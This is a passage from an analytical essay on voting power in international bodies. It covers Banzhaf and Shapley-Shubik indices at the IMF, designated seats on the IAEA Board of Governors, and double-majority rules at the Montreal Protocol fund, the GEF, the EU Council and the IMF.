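Abizadeh and Vetta go further and replace the Banzhaf measure. They consider three members who must decide unanimously. Each member's absolute Banzhaf power is 1/4, because a member's vote matters only if both others vote yes. Abizadeh and Vetta think it should be at least 1/3, since the three together control every decision and each has a veto. Their own measure also gives members partial credit for being on the winning side when their votes were not critical. It passes all five of their tests for how a measure should treat members with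 a veto, while the Banzhaf measure fails four. This result is not very strong evidence for their measure, because they designed the tests too, but their objection about unanimity is fair.

The main rival to the Banzhaf index is the older Shapley-Shubik index, from 1954. It assumes that members join a coalition in random order and measures how often each member's votes are the ones that bring it to the threshold. Kurz found that at a threshold of 85 per cent, this index clearly separates the United States from Japan, while the Banzhaf index hardly does. Felsenthal and Machover argue that the Shapley-Shubik index suits bodies whose members bargain over how to divide a prize, and the Banzhaf index suits those whose members vote on a proposal's merits. The IMF does both, since a loan decision is closer to a vote on the merits but a negotiation over quota shares divides a fixed total, so it isn't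 obvious that one index suits every decision.

### Losing votes and gaining power

A change in the weights can move a member's votes and its power in opposite directions. Suppose the three members in the example renegotiate their votes from 50, 30 and 20 to 45, 37 and 18, and keep the threshold at 51. C loses two votes, but B and C together now have 55 and can pass a proposal without A. Since any two members can now win, all three have equal power, and C's share rises from 1/5 to 1/3.

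This is known as the paradox of redistribution. Fischer and Schotter (1978) proved in *The inevitability of the “paradox of redistribution”* that it can occur in any voting body with enough members. It appeared in up to 30 per cent of their simulated cases. According to Petróczy's summary, Dreyer and Schotter found that under the Second Amendment to the IMF's founding treaty, 38 countries would lose voting weight but gain power by the Banzhaf index.

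In the example, C gains power because A has lost its veto, which a table of vote shares would not show. A government that judges a reform only by its own vote share could therefore oppose a change that helps it, or accept one that hurts it. In a body as large as the IMF, though, many of these changes in power are probably tiny, and a finance minister who has just lost votes may find it hard to defend the loss at home by citing the Banzhaf index.

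### Whether the coalitions are realistic

The most serious objection to these indices is that they treat all coalitions as equally likely, when states often vote in blocs. In a simple case from Petróczy, one member has 20 per cent of the votes, many small members share the rest equally, and a simple majority decides. With 50 small members, the large one has 48 per cent of the Banzhaf power. With 100 it has 74 per cent, and with 200 it has 98 per cent. The index treats the small members' votes as random, so they nearly balance and the large member almost always decides the result. But if the 200 small members voted together, they would have 80 per cent of the votes and the large member would have no power, even though the weights and the threshold were the same.

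Garrett and Tsebelis made this objection in a long dispute over the European Union's voting rules, arguing that an index can't explain how governments decide if it ignores what they want. Leech replies that the indices measure rules and are meant for designing institutions, not modelling behaviour. Coleman took a similar view in 1968, writing that his analysis could not predict behaviour by itself but was a useful input to predictions.

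The reply works for someone choosing a rule. Founders can't know who will be allied with whom in fifty years, so it makes sense to ask what a rule does before anyone has taken sides. But the reply doesn't justify every conclusion drawn from the indices. When Leech advises the United States that simple majorities would increase its influence, the preferences of the government and its actual allies and opponents matter.

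Several researchers have tried to include politics in calculations of voting power. Aleskerov and colleagues (2008), whose work Petróczy summarizes, gave more weight to coalitions of countries with close political and economic ties or in the same region. They also accounted for the two stages of voting on the IMF's executive board by multiplying a country's influence within its constituency by the constituency's influence on the board. By this measure, the constituency of the Netherlands had more power than the United States at an 85 per cent threshold. That is hard to reconcile with the American veto, so adding preferences does not solve the problem with high thresholds. In a later study, they estimated countries' willingness to cooperate from their trade with each other and found that these ties mattered more as the threshold rose, especially for small countries.

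Strand and Rapkin asked what would happen if whole regions voted together on the board. The United States kept the most power in nearly all their scenarios, but a united European bloc could match or overtake it. Asian countries struggled to do the same even as a group, and could manage it only in a wider Pacific coalition that the United States would dominate.

Leech and Leech studied the blocs that the IMF's own rules create and found that the constituency system gives small European countries such as Belgium and the Netherlands excessive influence. Restoring basic votes to their original share would help poorer countries, but the United States would still have a larger share of the power than of the votes.

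All of these calculations assume a yes-or-no vote, but some important decisions involve more than two options. When the board chooses a managing director from three candidates, the result can depend on whether the candidate with the most votes wins outright or has to face a runoff. *Influence in Weighted Committees* (2019) compares several voting rules using the IMF's votes before and after the 2016 reform. The reform increased the power of emerging economies under every rule tested. But according to Petróczy, the choice of rule often changed the distribution of influence more than the new weights did. In a related study, Mayer and Napel found that the United States does best when the candidate with the most votes wins outright, while the other directors do better with a runoff or a series of pairwise votes.

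## Board seats for the most advanced states: the IAEA and similar bodies

Every member of the IAEA's 35-seat Board of Governors has one vote. The states most advanced in nuclear technology get designated seats rather than extra votes, so they do not have to win election by the General Conference, the agency's assembly.

The Board has authority to carry out the agency's functions. It recommends the budget, which the General Conference can only approve or send back, and it appoints the Director General with the conference's approval. The conference normally meets once a year and the Board five times. Fyhr (2024), in *Steering the Atoms for Peace and Development*, argues that the Board is far more important than the conference in practice.

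### How Article VI fills the seats

Article VI of the IAEA's founding Statute sets out who sits on the Board, and NPT Briefing Book's *The International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reprints the text in force. Each year the outgoing Board designates the ten members it considers "most advanced" in atomic technology, including the production of source materials such as uranium. The Statute divides the world into eight areas: North America, Latin America, Western Europe, Eastern Europe, Africa, the Middle East and South Asia, South East Asia and the Pacific, and the Far East. If none of the ten is in a given area, the Board designates that area's most advanced member as well.

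In practice this produces 13 designated members. According to a table in the IAEA's *Amendment of Article VI of the Statute* (1995), Western Europe had four of these seats, North America and the Far East two each, and the other five areas one each. Three areas had none of the ten most advanced states, so each received a seat for its own most advanced state. The Statute does not fix the total at 13. If an African state replaced a Western European one among the ten, Africa would no longer need a separate seat, and the Board would shrink to 34.

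A state's chance of a designated seat depends partly on which other states are in its area. South Korea is in the same area as China and Japan, so it has to be among the world's ten most advanced members to qualify. A less advanced state can qualify by being the most advanced in an area that has none of the ten. One 1995 proposal would have increased the seats for the most advanced members from ten to twelve, with an informal agreement that South Korea and Ukraine would get the new seats.

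The General Conference elects the other 22 members. Latin America gets five of these seats, Western Europe and Africa get four each, Eastern Europe gets three, the Middle East and South Asia share two, and South East Asia and the Far East get one each. The remaining two seats rotate among areas in Africa and Asia. Elected members serve two years, so the conference fills about half the seats each year. In September 2025 it elected eleven members (IAEA, 2025).

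An elected member cannot stand again immediately for the same kind of seat. A designated member serves for only one year, but the Board can designate it again without limit. Over time this makes a large difference. In 1977 Pakistan pointed out that states in Africa, the Middle East and South Asia waited over nine years on average between turns on the Board, compared with under six years in the other areas (Mayhew 2026, *A Long and Tiresome Journey*, from the agency's archives).

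### A voice without a veto

The Board takes most decisions by a simple majority of the members present and voting. Designated and elected members each have one of the 35 votes, or about 2.9 per cent. A designated member's advantage is that it takes part every year, while most states spend years off the Board with no vote there.

If all 35 members vote, the 13 designated members need five others to pass an ordinary decision. But the amount of the budget needs a two-thirds majority, or 24 votes, so any 12 members can block it. The designated members could do so without help if they agreed.

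They often disagree, as they did over Iran. On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran was violating its non-proliferation commitments, the first such finding in nearly twenty years. Jones (2025), in *IAEA says Iran not complying with nuclear obligations*, reported that the United States, Britain, France and Germany drafted the resolution and that 19 members voted for it. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, 11 members abstained and two did not vote. AFP (2025), in *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'*, identified those two as Paraguay and Venezuela. The 19 votes were a majority of the 35-member Board, so the resolution would have passed even if all the other members had opposed it.

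The Board designated twelve states in 1973, and China has held a designated seat since 1984. These 13 states were all on the Board for the Iran vote. *Armenia abstains from IAEA Board of Governors resolution vote condemning Iran* (2025) lists eight of them as voting yes: the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Canada, Japan and Australia. Russia and China voted no, and India, Brazil and South Africa abstained.

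Russia and China had also lost a vote on Iran a year earlier, casting the only votes against a resolution that passed with 20 in favour and 12 abstentions, according to The Iran Primer's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran* (2024). In 2026 they again failed to stop the Board, which voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council, according to The Express Tribune's *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council*.

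In the Security Council, however, Russia and China each have a veto. If they lose a Board vote on whether Iran has broken the rules, they can still stop the Council from imposing sanctions. This probably makes equal votes on the Board easier for them to accept. Powerful states without a veto, such as India or Japan, have no such protection.

A state that is always on the Board also has influence beyond its vote. Fyhr describes a tradition in Vienna of seeking consensus, although the Board has voted more often in recent years. When members negotiate a text that nobody will oppose, a state with a constant presence can influence every draft. Its diplomats also know the earlier compromises, while a newly elected member may have only two years to learn them.

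### The bargain of 1955 and 1956

Fyhr calls the composition of the Board the most difficult question in the negotiations that created the IAEA. In August 1955 the United States sent a draft statute to 84 governments. It proposed a Board of 16 members in three categories:

- five designated members that contributed the most technical assistance and nuclear material
- five more designated members from among the main producers and contributors of nuclear material
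- six members elected by the General Conference, with regard to geography and other contributions

Ten of the 16 would therefore have held designated seats. Israel commented that no major international organization chose its governing body by "so tortuous a method".

Twelve countries revised the draft in Washington in 1956. According to Mayhew, most of them accepted that the largest contributors should have designated seats, but some, especially developing countries, had doubts about the second category. Burma feared a "monopoly" by a few states, and Denmark warned of "a new division of nations into groups of unequal status". Egypt argued that countries claiming a seat for their superiority in atomic energy should have to prove that superiority.

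Belgium, then a major supplier of uranium from its colony in the Congo, argued that producers should have seats as a right because without them "there would be no Agency". India objected that a few industrially advanced countries were likely to dominate the Board. Its delegate said this would create, in the atomic age, "a colonial situation as bad or worse than any" before it.

The twelve settled on a Board of 23. Five seats went to the five most advanced members, and five to the most advanced member in each of the five areas not represented among them. Two went to uranium producers chosen from Belgium, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Portugal, and one to a supplier of technical assistance. The General Conference elected the remaining ten.

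India had suggested dividing the world into eight areas, and the final list was close to its proposal. India received a designated seat on the first Board as the most advanced state in South Asia, and Brazil, South Africa, Australia and Japan qualified in the same way for their own areas. Including the leader of each area gave several countries that were not nuclear powers a reason to support designated seats. The arrangement did less for countries that were neither world leaders nor leaders in their area.

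The draft then went to a conference of 86 states in New York, where the countries that had negotiated it resisted changes to what they called a "delicate balance". The Philippines proposed filling the three seats for producers and technical assistance by election, but did not insist on a vote because it wanted to help establish the agency. The conference rejected a guarantee of two elected seats for Africa and the Middle East, which then formed a single area.

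### From a designated majority to an elected one

That rejection caused trouble at the first election, in 1957. Egypt won the one elected seat set aside for Africa and the Middle East, but Morocco failed to win another. Some governments believed the negotiators had informally promised the area a second seat. In 1961 the General Conference approved two more elected seats, and the change took effect in 1963.

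A larger reform followed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, which requires states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards. Developing countries wanted more say in an agency that was about to inspect many more of them. In 1970 the General Conference approved a new composition for the Board by 54 votes to 9, with 13 abstentions, and the change took effect in 1973. It abolished the seats for uranium producers and providers of technical assistance. It also raised the number of seats designated for the world's most advanced nuclear states from five to nine, and the number of elected members from 12 to 22.

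The next table shows the results. The membership figures come from an Egyptian statement that Mayhew quotes and, for 2023, from Fyhr.

| Year | Designated seats | Elected seats | Total | Designated share | IAEA members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 13 | 10 | 23 | 57% | 60 |
| 1963 | 13 | 12 | 25 | 52% | 75 |
| 1973 | 12 | 22 | 34 | 35% | 103 |
| 2023 | 13 | 22 | 35 | 37% | 178 |

Until 1973 the designated members, voting together, could outvote the elected ones, but since then the elected members have had the majority. Of the 23 Board members that commented on the proposals for this change, 20 supported the one that passed, including advanced states such as the United States, Britain, France, Canada and Japan. The main opposition came from the Soviet Union and its allies, which objected to giving Western Europe more designated seats. Western governments evidently cared more about having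 a secure seat than about keeping a majority for designated members, whose interests differed anyway.

### The search for a measure of "most advanced"

Egypt's demand for proof in 1956 never led to an agreed test. Article VI does not define "most advanced", and governments have proposed different definitions. In 1969 Pakistan argued that only states with nuclear weapons could claim permanent seats. Belgium preferred to count a state's nuclear power capacity and its work on the fuel cycle, which runs from enriching uranium to managing waste.

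In 1982, Spain proposed designating the countries with the greatest capacity to generate nuclear power, using figures verified by the IAEA. This capacity was easy to measure, but Spain also wanted the number of seats to grow with the agency's membership. It expected 20 countries to qualify for designation in 1983 and 23 by 1987. Many governments were unwilling to go that far, and the Soviet Union called a later version of the plan "radical".

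In 1988 a working group examined six models for dividing the Board's seats:

- the number of member states in each area
- population
- the level of nuclear power development
- nuclear research capability
- production of uranium and other source materials
- financial contributions to the agency

The group concluded that this showed "the futility of adopting any single factor as the 'touchstone'" for an ideal Board. It was studying how to divide seats, not defining "most advanced", but three of its six models would be obvious measures of nuclear advancement, and they can produce different lists of countries. A state may mine a lot of uranium without building reactors, or run many reactors on imported fuel.

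Combining several measures avoids that problem, but someone must decide how much each one counts. Three experts, Aamodt, Binner and Böhm, drew up a points system in 1989, and Belgium circulated it in 1995 during talks on the Board. The system gives each country a mark of up to 7 on each of seven items, multiplies the marks by fixed weights and adds them up. The table applies it to two invented countries.

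| Item | Weight | Marks for country A | Marks for country B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power and industrial capability | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Fuel cycle | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Safety and radiation protection | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Research | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| International collaboration | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Uses in medicine, farming and other fields | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Uranium production | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| **Weighted total** | | **141** | **125** |

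Country A scores higher than B because it has a large nuclear industry. If every item counted equally, B would win by 29 marks to 25. Uranium production has the lowest weight, although Belgium had argued in 1956 that producers were entitled to seats. The experts also advised treating countries with nearly equal totals as equals. That is sensible, since the marks rest on judgement, but it doesn't help the Board choose between two closely matched countries competing for the last seat.

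The Philippines submitted a different list in 1995. Its nuclear research institute suggested 13 criteria and left out the ability to make nuclear weapons, because the IAEA promotes peaceful uses. Some of its indicators were relative to a country's size, such as nuclear workers per million people and nuclear research spending as a share of national income. These would help a small country with an intensive programme. The Philippine government also wanted to limit the Board to countries that had joined the NPT or a comparable agreement, which would have threatened India's seat because India was outside the NPT.

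The 1995 talks produced no agreement on either list. Turkey's ambassador, who had chaired them, told the Board that the agency's staff should not have to choose the criteria because this was "a highly political task", according to an addendum to the IAEA's *Amendment of Article VI of the Statute* (1995). The Board gave the job to a group of experts open to all members. By 1997 the criteria had "a fair measure of support", but the group could not agree on how to weight them. The Board's chair proposed adopting the list as non-binding guidelines within a wider package, but the package failed. Mayhew finds that nobody has made a comparable attempt since.

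The experts were working with things that are fairly easy to observe, such as reactors and enrichment plants, but they had difficulty because each government could work out which weights would favour it.

### Designation without a formula

Each June, the outgoing Board chooses the designated members for the following year by judgement and habit. The 1995 talks ended with a recommendation to keep designating members in alphabetical order. Mayhew notes that 1957 was the only year in which the Board stated explicitly which members were the most advanced in the world and which were leaders of their areas.

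An alphabetical list lets the Board avoid publishing a ranking or explaining why one country's research counts for less than another's reactors. But a country left off the list has no score to challenge and no published standard to meet. South Korea complained in 1995 that designation was subject to "vested interests" and that the Board had failed to adjust to changes among nuclear powers. It asked for objective criteria and a more transparent process.

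The designated members take part in choosing the next ones, so they can vote for themselves, but the 22 elected members could outvote them. The Board has no formula for deciding which states are most advanced. This usually protects existing members, but it also allowed the Board to remove one for political reasons. In 1977 the Board replaced South Africa with Egypt as the designated most advanced state in Africa. Opposition to apartheid explains this decision much better than any change in the two countries' nuclear technology.

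### Reserved seats in three other organizations

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets standards for air travel, has a Council of 36 members. Its assembly elects them every three years under Article 50 of the Chicago Convention, ICAO's founding treaty. The assembly must give adequate representation to states "of chief importance in air transport", to those that contribute most to facilities for international air navigation, and to all major regions. The treaty sets no threshold of passengers or flights for importance. Even a state that plainly meets the description has to win enough votes, and Russia lost its seat in 2022 because it did not.

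In the International Labour Organization (ILO), ten states "of chief industrial importance" hold reserved seats on the Governing Body, its executive board. Governments have 28 of the 56 seats, and employers and workers have 14 each, so the ten states have less than a fifth of the votes. The ILO's constitution does not define industrial importance, but it provides a procedure for deciding which states qualify. An impartial committee considers the question before the Governing Body chooses, and a state that disagrees can appeal to the ILO's assembly. India contested its exclusion from the first list and gained a place in 1922, while still under British rule.

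The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) comes closest to allocating seats by a public statistic. Its Executive Council has 41 members with two-year terms and can, among other things, stop some inspections. Each region has a quota, part of which goes to the states with the most significant chemical industries in that region. These states get five of the ten seats for Western and similar states, four of nine for Asia, three of nine for Africa, three of seven for Latin America and one of five for Eastern Europe. The 41st seat alternates between Asia and Latin America. The founding treaty bases the choice on internationally published data, but regional groups also take other factors into account. The assembly then elects the Council, and in 2023 it did not re-elect Russia despite the country's large chemical industry.

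Russia did not need the assembly's votes for its seat on the IAEA Board, because the Board itself designates its most advanced members. When the Board made its designations for 2026–27, the European Union (2026) called it unacceptable that Russia, a designated member, continued to violate another member's territory, but it took note of the decision and acknowledged that it was based on Article VI. This method protects a technically advanced state from losing its seat for being unpopular, unless a majority of the Board is willing to act as it did against South Africa. Whether this is a strength depends on the purpose of the seat. An agency that inspects nuclear facilities has good reason to keep a country with a large nuclear industry involved, however other governments judge its conduct.

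### Whether the Board perpetuates itself

Since 2015 Iran has repeatedly criticized the "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent membership" of technically advanced states on the Board. Iran has an interest in weakening the Board, which investigates it, but its description is largely accurate. The United States said in 1969 that the designated seats already amounted to "11 de facto permanent members". All ten states that received seats for advanced technology on the first Board were members again in June 2025, nearly seventy years later.

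The Philippines objected more generally in 1988 that unequal membership could not be justified in a body open to all states. Under the present rules, even a state that accepts some inequality may find it hard to move up. South Korea concluded that newcomers could join the Board only if they replaced present members or the agency added seats, and that the Board would not replace anyone. Adding seats requires an amendment to the Statute, and the one the General Conference approved in 1999 has still not taken effect. Another 12 states cannot stand for election because they belong to no area group.

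Defenders of the present arrangement reply that the Board must be able to act. In the 1995 debate, Russia said the Board could respond quickly because of its composition. Britain expected a larger Board to hold longer meetings and be less efficient, and Japan said experience showed that decision-making bodies became less effective as they grew. Nigeria answered that earlier enlargements had not undermined the Board. The votes on Iran also suggest that 35 members can still decide a contested question.

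Even if smaller boards do work better, that does little to settle who should sit on them, since a small board could consist entirely of elected states. Switzerland took the efficiency argument further than anyone else in 1995, and it wanted only 15 to 20 members, with as few designated ones as possible.

Italy gave a better reason for designated seats in 1969. It said the original idea behind the Statute was that geographical representation had to be combined with the need for the most advanced states to take part "directly and continuously" in the agency's work, and India welcomed this account. These states have much of the expertise and material that the IAEA depends on, and elections with compulsory breaks would regularly leave some of them out. But this argument supports continuous membership only while a state remains among the most advanced. An appeal like the ILO's would at least let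 an excluded state make its case outside the Board.

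## Majorities counted in two groups: the Montreal Protocol fund and its relatives

The Montreal Protocol's fund helps developing countries give up chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. The protocol sorts its members into two groups rather than ranking them by wealth or technology, and neither group can decide how to spend the fund's money without support from the other.

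The fund's executive board, called the Executive Committee, has 14 members, seven from developing countries and seven from developed ones. Under the *Terms of reference of the Executive Committee*, published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), each group chooses its own seven, and the Meeting of the Parties, the protocol's assembly, endorses them for one calendar year. The groups take turns providing the chair, and the group without the chair provides the vice-chair. UNEP's *Membership of the Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund* lists the developing members for 2026 as Brazil, Cameroon, Cuba, India, Kuwait, Lesotho and Mexico, and the developed members as Australia, Austria, Belgium, France, Japan, Kazakhstan and the United States.

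The committee sets the criteria for projects, draws up the fund's plan and approves any project that costs more than $500,000. The United States supplies about 25 per cent of the contributions, according to GAO's *International Environment* (1997), a report by the US Congress's audit office. The United States has no guaranteed seat on the committee, but its group chooses it in most years, which gives it one vote in 14.

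### Ten votes out of fourteen

The committee must first try to reach consensus. If that fails, a proposal needs two-thirds of the members present and voting, including a majority of the developing members and a majority of the developed ones. When all 14 vote, it needs ten votes, with at least four from each group.

| Developing members in favour | Developed members in favour | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
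| 6 | 4 | 10 | Passes |
| 7 | 3 | 10 | Fails, because most developed members oppose it |
| 5 | 4 | 9 | Fails, because it is one vote short of two-thirds |

Any four members of the same group can therefore block a decision, and so can any five members from both groups. No single country has a veto, so the United States needs three other developed members to block a project.

Most of this protection comes from the even split of seats. Even without the requirement for a majority in each group, any ten votes out of 14 would include at least three from each group. That requirement rules out only 70 of the 1,471 ways to reach ten votes or more, those in which all of one group and just three of the other vote yes.

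Abstentions weaken the protection because members that abstain don't count as voting, so a group that wants to stop a decision has to vote against it. Suppose all seven developing members vote yes, while two developed members vote yes, one votes no and four abstain. The proposal passes with nine of the ten votes cast and a majority of those voting in each group, even though only two of the seven developed members supported it.

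### The London bargain of 1990

The original 1987 protocol had no such fund, and China and India stayed out. Cuts in the rich countries would have achieved much less if large developing countries had kept building factories that used CFCs. This gave the developing countries bargaining power that poor countries rarely have in negotiations over aid.

At talks in Geneva in May 1990, they asked for grants from a fund that the protocol's members would control, with money additional to existing aid. UNEP's *Report of the Second Session of the Third Meeting* (1990) records that one delegation wanted to work through the World Bank instead, where votes depend on capital, and to use money the bank already had. The report does not name this delegation, but it was almost certainly the United States. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that the American government changed its position on the fund in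 June, after Margaret Thatcher and others had urged President Bush to do so.

The delegates in Geneva had agreed on a committee with "balanced representation" of the two groups. UNEP's *Draft Decisions on the Financial Mechanism* (1990), dated 28 May, proposed seven seats for each group but included no rule for how the committee would vote. It also proposed that the assembly adopt the fund's budget by an ordinary two-thirds majority if consensus failed. By the end of the London meeting on 29 June, governments had written a requirement for majorities in both groups into the treaty, so they probably settled the voting rule during the last month of negotiations.

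China announced during the meeting that it would move to join, and a day later India's environment minister, Maneka Gandhi, promised to recommend that India do the same. The Los Angeles Times reported that India's decision followed days of heated negotiation over access to substitute chemicals. Money and technology probably mattered more to both countries than the voting rule, but the rule gave them some assurance that donors could not later change the terms of the aid alone.

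*The Multilateral Ozone Fund*, a case study of the fund's development, calls equal voting power for developing countries "an almost revolutionary precedent" in their relations with industrial countries. Developing countries defended the arrangement in 1992, when governments argued over whether to keep the fund. A Malaysian delegate called the fund "a unique experiment, with equal voting rights for North and South" and said developing countries trusted it, unlike the Global Environment Facility (GEF), an environmental fund then being piloted at the World Bank. India Environment Portal's *Anxiety helps hasten ozone safety deadlines* reports that governments made the ozone fund permanent, subject to a review in 1995, and pledged $113 million for 1994, up from just under $100 million the year before.

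Recipients would have controlled the UN Capital Development Fund, but donors hold half the seats on the ozone fund's committee. Under the treaty, any vote on the budget in the assembly also needs a majority of donors, so recipients cannot vote themselves a larger fund. Donors had paid over 92 per cent of their agreed contributions for 1991 to 2003, excluding disputed amounts, according to UNEP's *Evaluation of the financial mechanism of the Montreal Protocol* (2004), prepared by the consultancy ICF.

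### How the rule for tightening controls changed

The London meeting also changed how members tighten the limits on chemicals that the protocol already controls. These decisions, called adjustments, bind every member, including those that voted against them. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

The Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993) contains both the old and new rules. Both require members to try for consensus first and then allow a two-thirds majority. In the 1987 text, the countries in that majority also had to represent "at least fifty per cent of the total consumption of the controlled substances". The 1990 text replaced this condition with separate majorities of developing and developed members, and took effect in August 1992 for the countries that had ratified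 it.

The original rule was a form of weighted voting in which a country's weight was its share of the chemicals that all members used, so heavy users could block a tighter limit even if most other countries wanted one. This gave a say to the countries that would have to make the largest cuts, most of which were rich in 1987. Governments have seldom replaced a weight based on members' size or activity with one based on groups.

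The old weights would also have shifted as the protocol succeeded. Developed countries agreed to end their consumption of CFCs by 1996, apart from essential uses, while developing countries faced no limit until 1999. Between those dates, developing countries would have had nearly all of the remaining CFC consumption and thus most of the weight for that group of chemicals. Developed countries would have lost their protection by complying with the treaty, and the same problem affects any weight based on an activity that the organization is trying to reduce.

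Group majorities do not depend on consumption, but their effect has changed as countries have joined. The UNEP draft of May 1990 lists 30 developed states and 26 developing ones. If all 56 had voted, a two-thirds majority would have required 38 votes, so the developed states would have needed only eight developing ones to join them. The requirement for a majority among developing countries therefore mattered a great deal to them.

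Today the protocol has 198 parties, nearly 150 of them in the developing group. A two-thirds majority is 132, so the developing countries could reach it without a single developed one. If everyone votes, any two-thirds majority must also include more than 80 developing countries, which is already most of them. The group requirement protected developing countries in 1990, but it no longer adds to their protection when everyone votes. Although its wording has not changed, it now protects developed countries, because about 25 of them can use it to block a decision that all the other parties support.

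### A voting rule that members have not had to use

By 2005 the Executive Committee had never voted. *Framework for the Future* (Kemp 2014), a study of whether the UN climate convention should allow voting, reports that the Montreal Protocol's members had also passed all their decisions by consensus.

The double majority still matters. Kemp argues that the possibility of a vote makes consensus easier to reach. When every member has a veto, a single objector can hold out until it gets what it wants. In 2013, for example, Russia held up one of the climate convention's negotiating bodies for two weeks by refusing to adopt its agenda. On the ozone fund's committee, the other 13 members can outvote a single objector, so it has a reason to settle. Four objectors from the same group are in a much stronger position, because the rest cannot pass anything without at least one of them.

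However, the record of consensus is only weak evidence for this argument. Kemp cites a survey by Hovi and Sprinz in which 79 per cent of international institutions practised consensus, though only 47 per cent had it in their rules. Many bodies with different voting rules evidently avoid votes too. The ozone fund also had an easier task than most, with a short list of chemicals, fixed deadlines and donors willing to pay.

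Giving each group a veto has not paralysed the fund. When ICF looked for weaknesses in how the committee made decisions, it did not report deadlock. It found fairly minor problems, such as new members having trouble learning the precedents and delayed projects taking up too much meeting time. By the end of 2003 the fund had supported about 4,600 projects in 134 developing countries. MOPAN's *Multilateral Fund for the Implementation of the Montreal Protocol* (2020), an assessment by a network of 19 donor countries, calls the fund's structure "effective and enduring". It found that the fund had met or was on course to meet the great majority of its targets for developing countries, although programmes often ran late.

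### Counting the same members twice

An organization can also require a double majority by counting all its members' votes twice, for example once by number of states and once by contributions. Nobody then has to decide which group each state belongs to.

The GEF adopted this design when governments restructured it in 1994. If its Council cannot reach consensus, a decision needs support from countries that make up 60 per cent of the participants and supply 60 per cent of the contributions. Recipients can therefore block a decision if they make up more than 40 per cent of the participants, and donors can block one if they supply more than 40 per cent of the contributions. By 2007 the Council had never voted under this rule, according to *Bridging the democratic deficit* (Chowla, Oatham and Wren, 2007). The GEF still says it makes all its decisions by consensus.

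The Council of the European Union, where national ministers meet, uses population for its second count. Since 2014 most of its decisions have needed the support of 55 per cent of the member states, or 15 of 27, with at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Germany, France and Italy together have well over 35 per cent of the population, but they cannot block a decision by themselves because the rules require a fourth state to join them.

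The previous EU rule shows why negotiators find multiple majorities attractive. Governments preparing for the enlargement of the EU could not agree on whether to count weighted votes, states or population, so they adopted all three, as Chowla and colleagues recount. A decision needed about 72 per cent of the weighted votes and a majority of the states, and any government could ask for a check that the states in favour represented 62 per cent of the population. Adding counts let each side keep the principle it had argued for but made the rule more complicated.

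The IMF has required a double majority to amend its founding treaty since the start. An amendment needs the support of three-fifths of the members and 85 per cent of the votes. With 191 members, three-fifths means 115, so any 77 members can block an amendment, however few votes they have.

The table compares these rules, assuming that every member votes.

| Body | First requirement | Second requirement | Who can block |
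|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone fund's Executive Committee | Two-thirds of 14 members | Majority in each group of seven | Five members, or four from one group |
| Montreal Protocol, tighter limits | Two-thirds of all members | Majority in each group | More than a third of all members, or half of either group |
| GEF Council | 60% of participants | 60% of contributions | More than 40% on either count |
| EU Council | 55% of states | 65% of population | 13 states, or at least four with more than 35% of the population |
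| IMF, amendments | Three-fifths of members | 85% of votes | 77 members, or any with more than 15% of the votes |

Other bodies also divide their members into groups. The two committees of the Climate Investment Funds, which pay for climate projects in developing countries, each have eight seats for recipients and eight for contributors, according to CIF's *Delivering concessional finance*. To amend its founding treaty, the African Development Bank needs the support of two-thirds of all members with three-quarters of all votes, and the same proportions among its African members. The International Seabed Authority counts votes in four groups of states with different interests in mining the ocean floor.

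When the groups vote separately, each side must win over part of the other, and a large donor counts no more than a small one within its group. Under the GEF's double count, a large donor keeps its weight, so one that supplied more than 40 per cent of the money would have a veto. The double count therefore suits large members better, and it is easier to add to an organization that already has weighted votes.

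### A proposal for ordinary decisions at the IMF

Several researchers have suggested a double majority for the IMF's ordinary decisions as well. The most detailed plan comes from Chowla and colleagues, who wrote it for two campaign groups, the One World Trust and the Bretton Woods Project. It would leave quotas and votes unchanged but add a count of member states, with the same threshold in each count. A loan would need more than half of the votes and more than half of the members. Decisions that now need 70 or 85 per cent of the votes would also need the same share of the members.

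On the executive board, each director would cast both the constituency's weighted votes and one vote for each country in it. Based on 2025 membership and votes, the American director would have 16.49 per cent of the weighted votes and 0.5 per cent of the country votes. The three directors for 45 African countries would together have 4.6 per cent of the weighted votes and 23.6 per cent of the country votes.

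Chowla and colleagues calculated how this proposal would have changed voting in 2007. That year, the eight directors from the seven largest advanced economies and Belgium could pass an ordinary decision against all the others, although they represented only 35 countries. An increase in the interest rate paid to creditors needed 70 per cent of the votes. To stop one, the 48 largest developing countries outside the OECD would all have had to vote together, including both China and Saudi Arabia, which had large reserves and would have gained from the increase. Under the proposal, any 60 countries could have stopped it.

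The second count changes how much power each member has. Suppose four members have 60, 20, 10 and 10 votes, and a proposal needs more than half the votes. The largest member decides everything and has all of the power on the Banzhaf index. If a proposal also needs the support of at least three members, the largest still has a veto but needs two partners to pass anything. Its share of the power falls to 40 per cent, and the other three have 20 per cent each.

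Strand and Rapkin (2005), in *Voting Power Implications of a Double Majority Voting Procedure*, simulated several versions of a double majority rule for the IMF's board, using two measures of voting power. They found that the rule would increase the power of developing countries. They thought its main virtue was that developed countries would have to take more account of the countries that the IMF's decisions affect most.

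The effect of a double majority depends heavily on what the second count includes. The Bretton Woods Project's *Double majority decision making at the IMF* (October 2007) compares two versions of the idea, which the IMF's incoming managing director, Dominique Strauss-Kahn, had already accepted in general terms. One version gives each director an equal vote in the second count, and the other counts the countries each director represents.

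| Directors from | Share of weighted votes | Share if directors count equally | Share if countries count equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced economies | 66% | 50% | 42% |
| Developing Africa | 4% | 8.3% | 25% |

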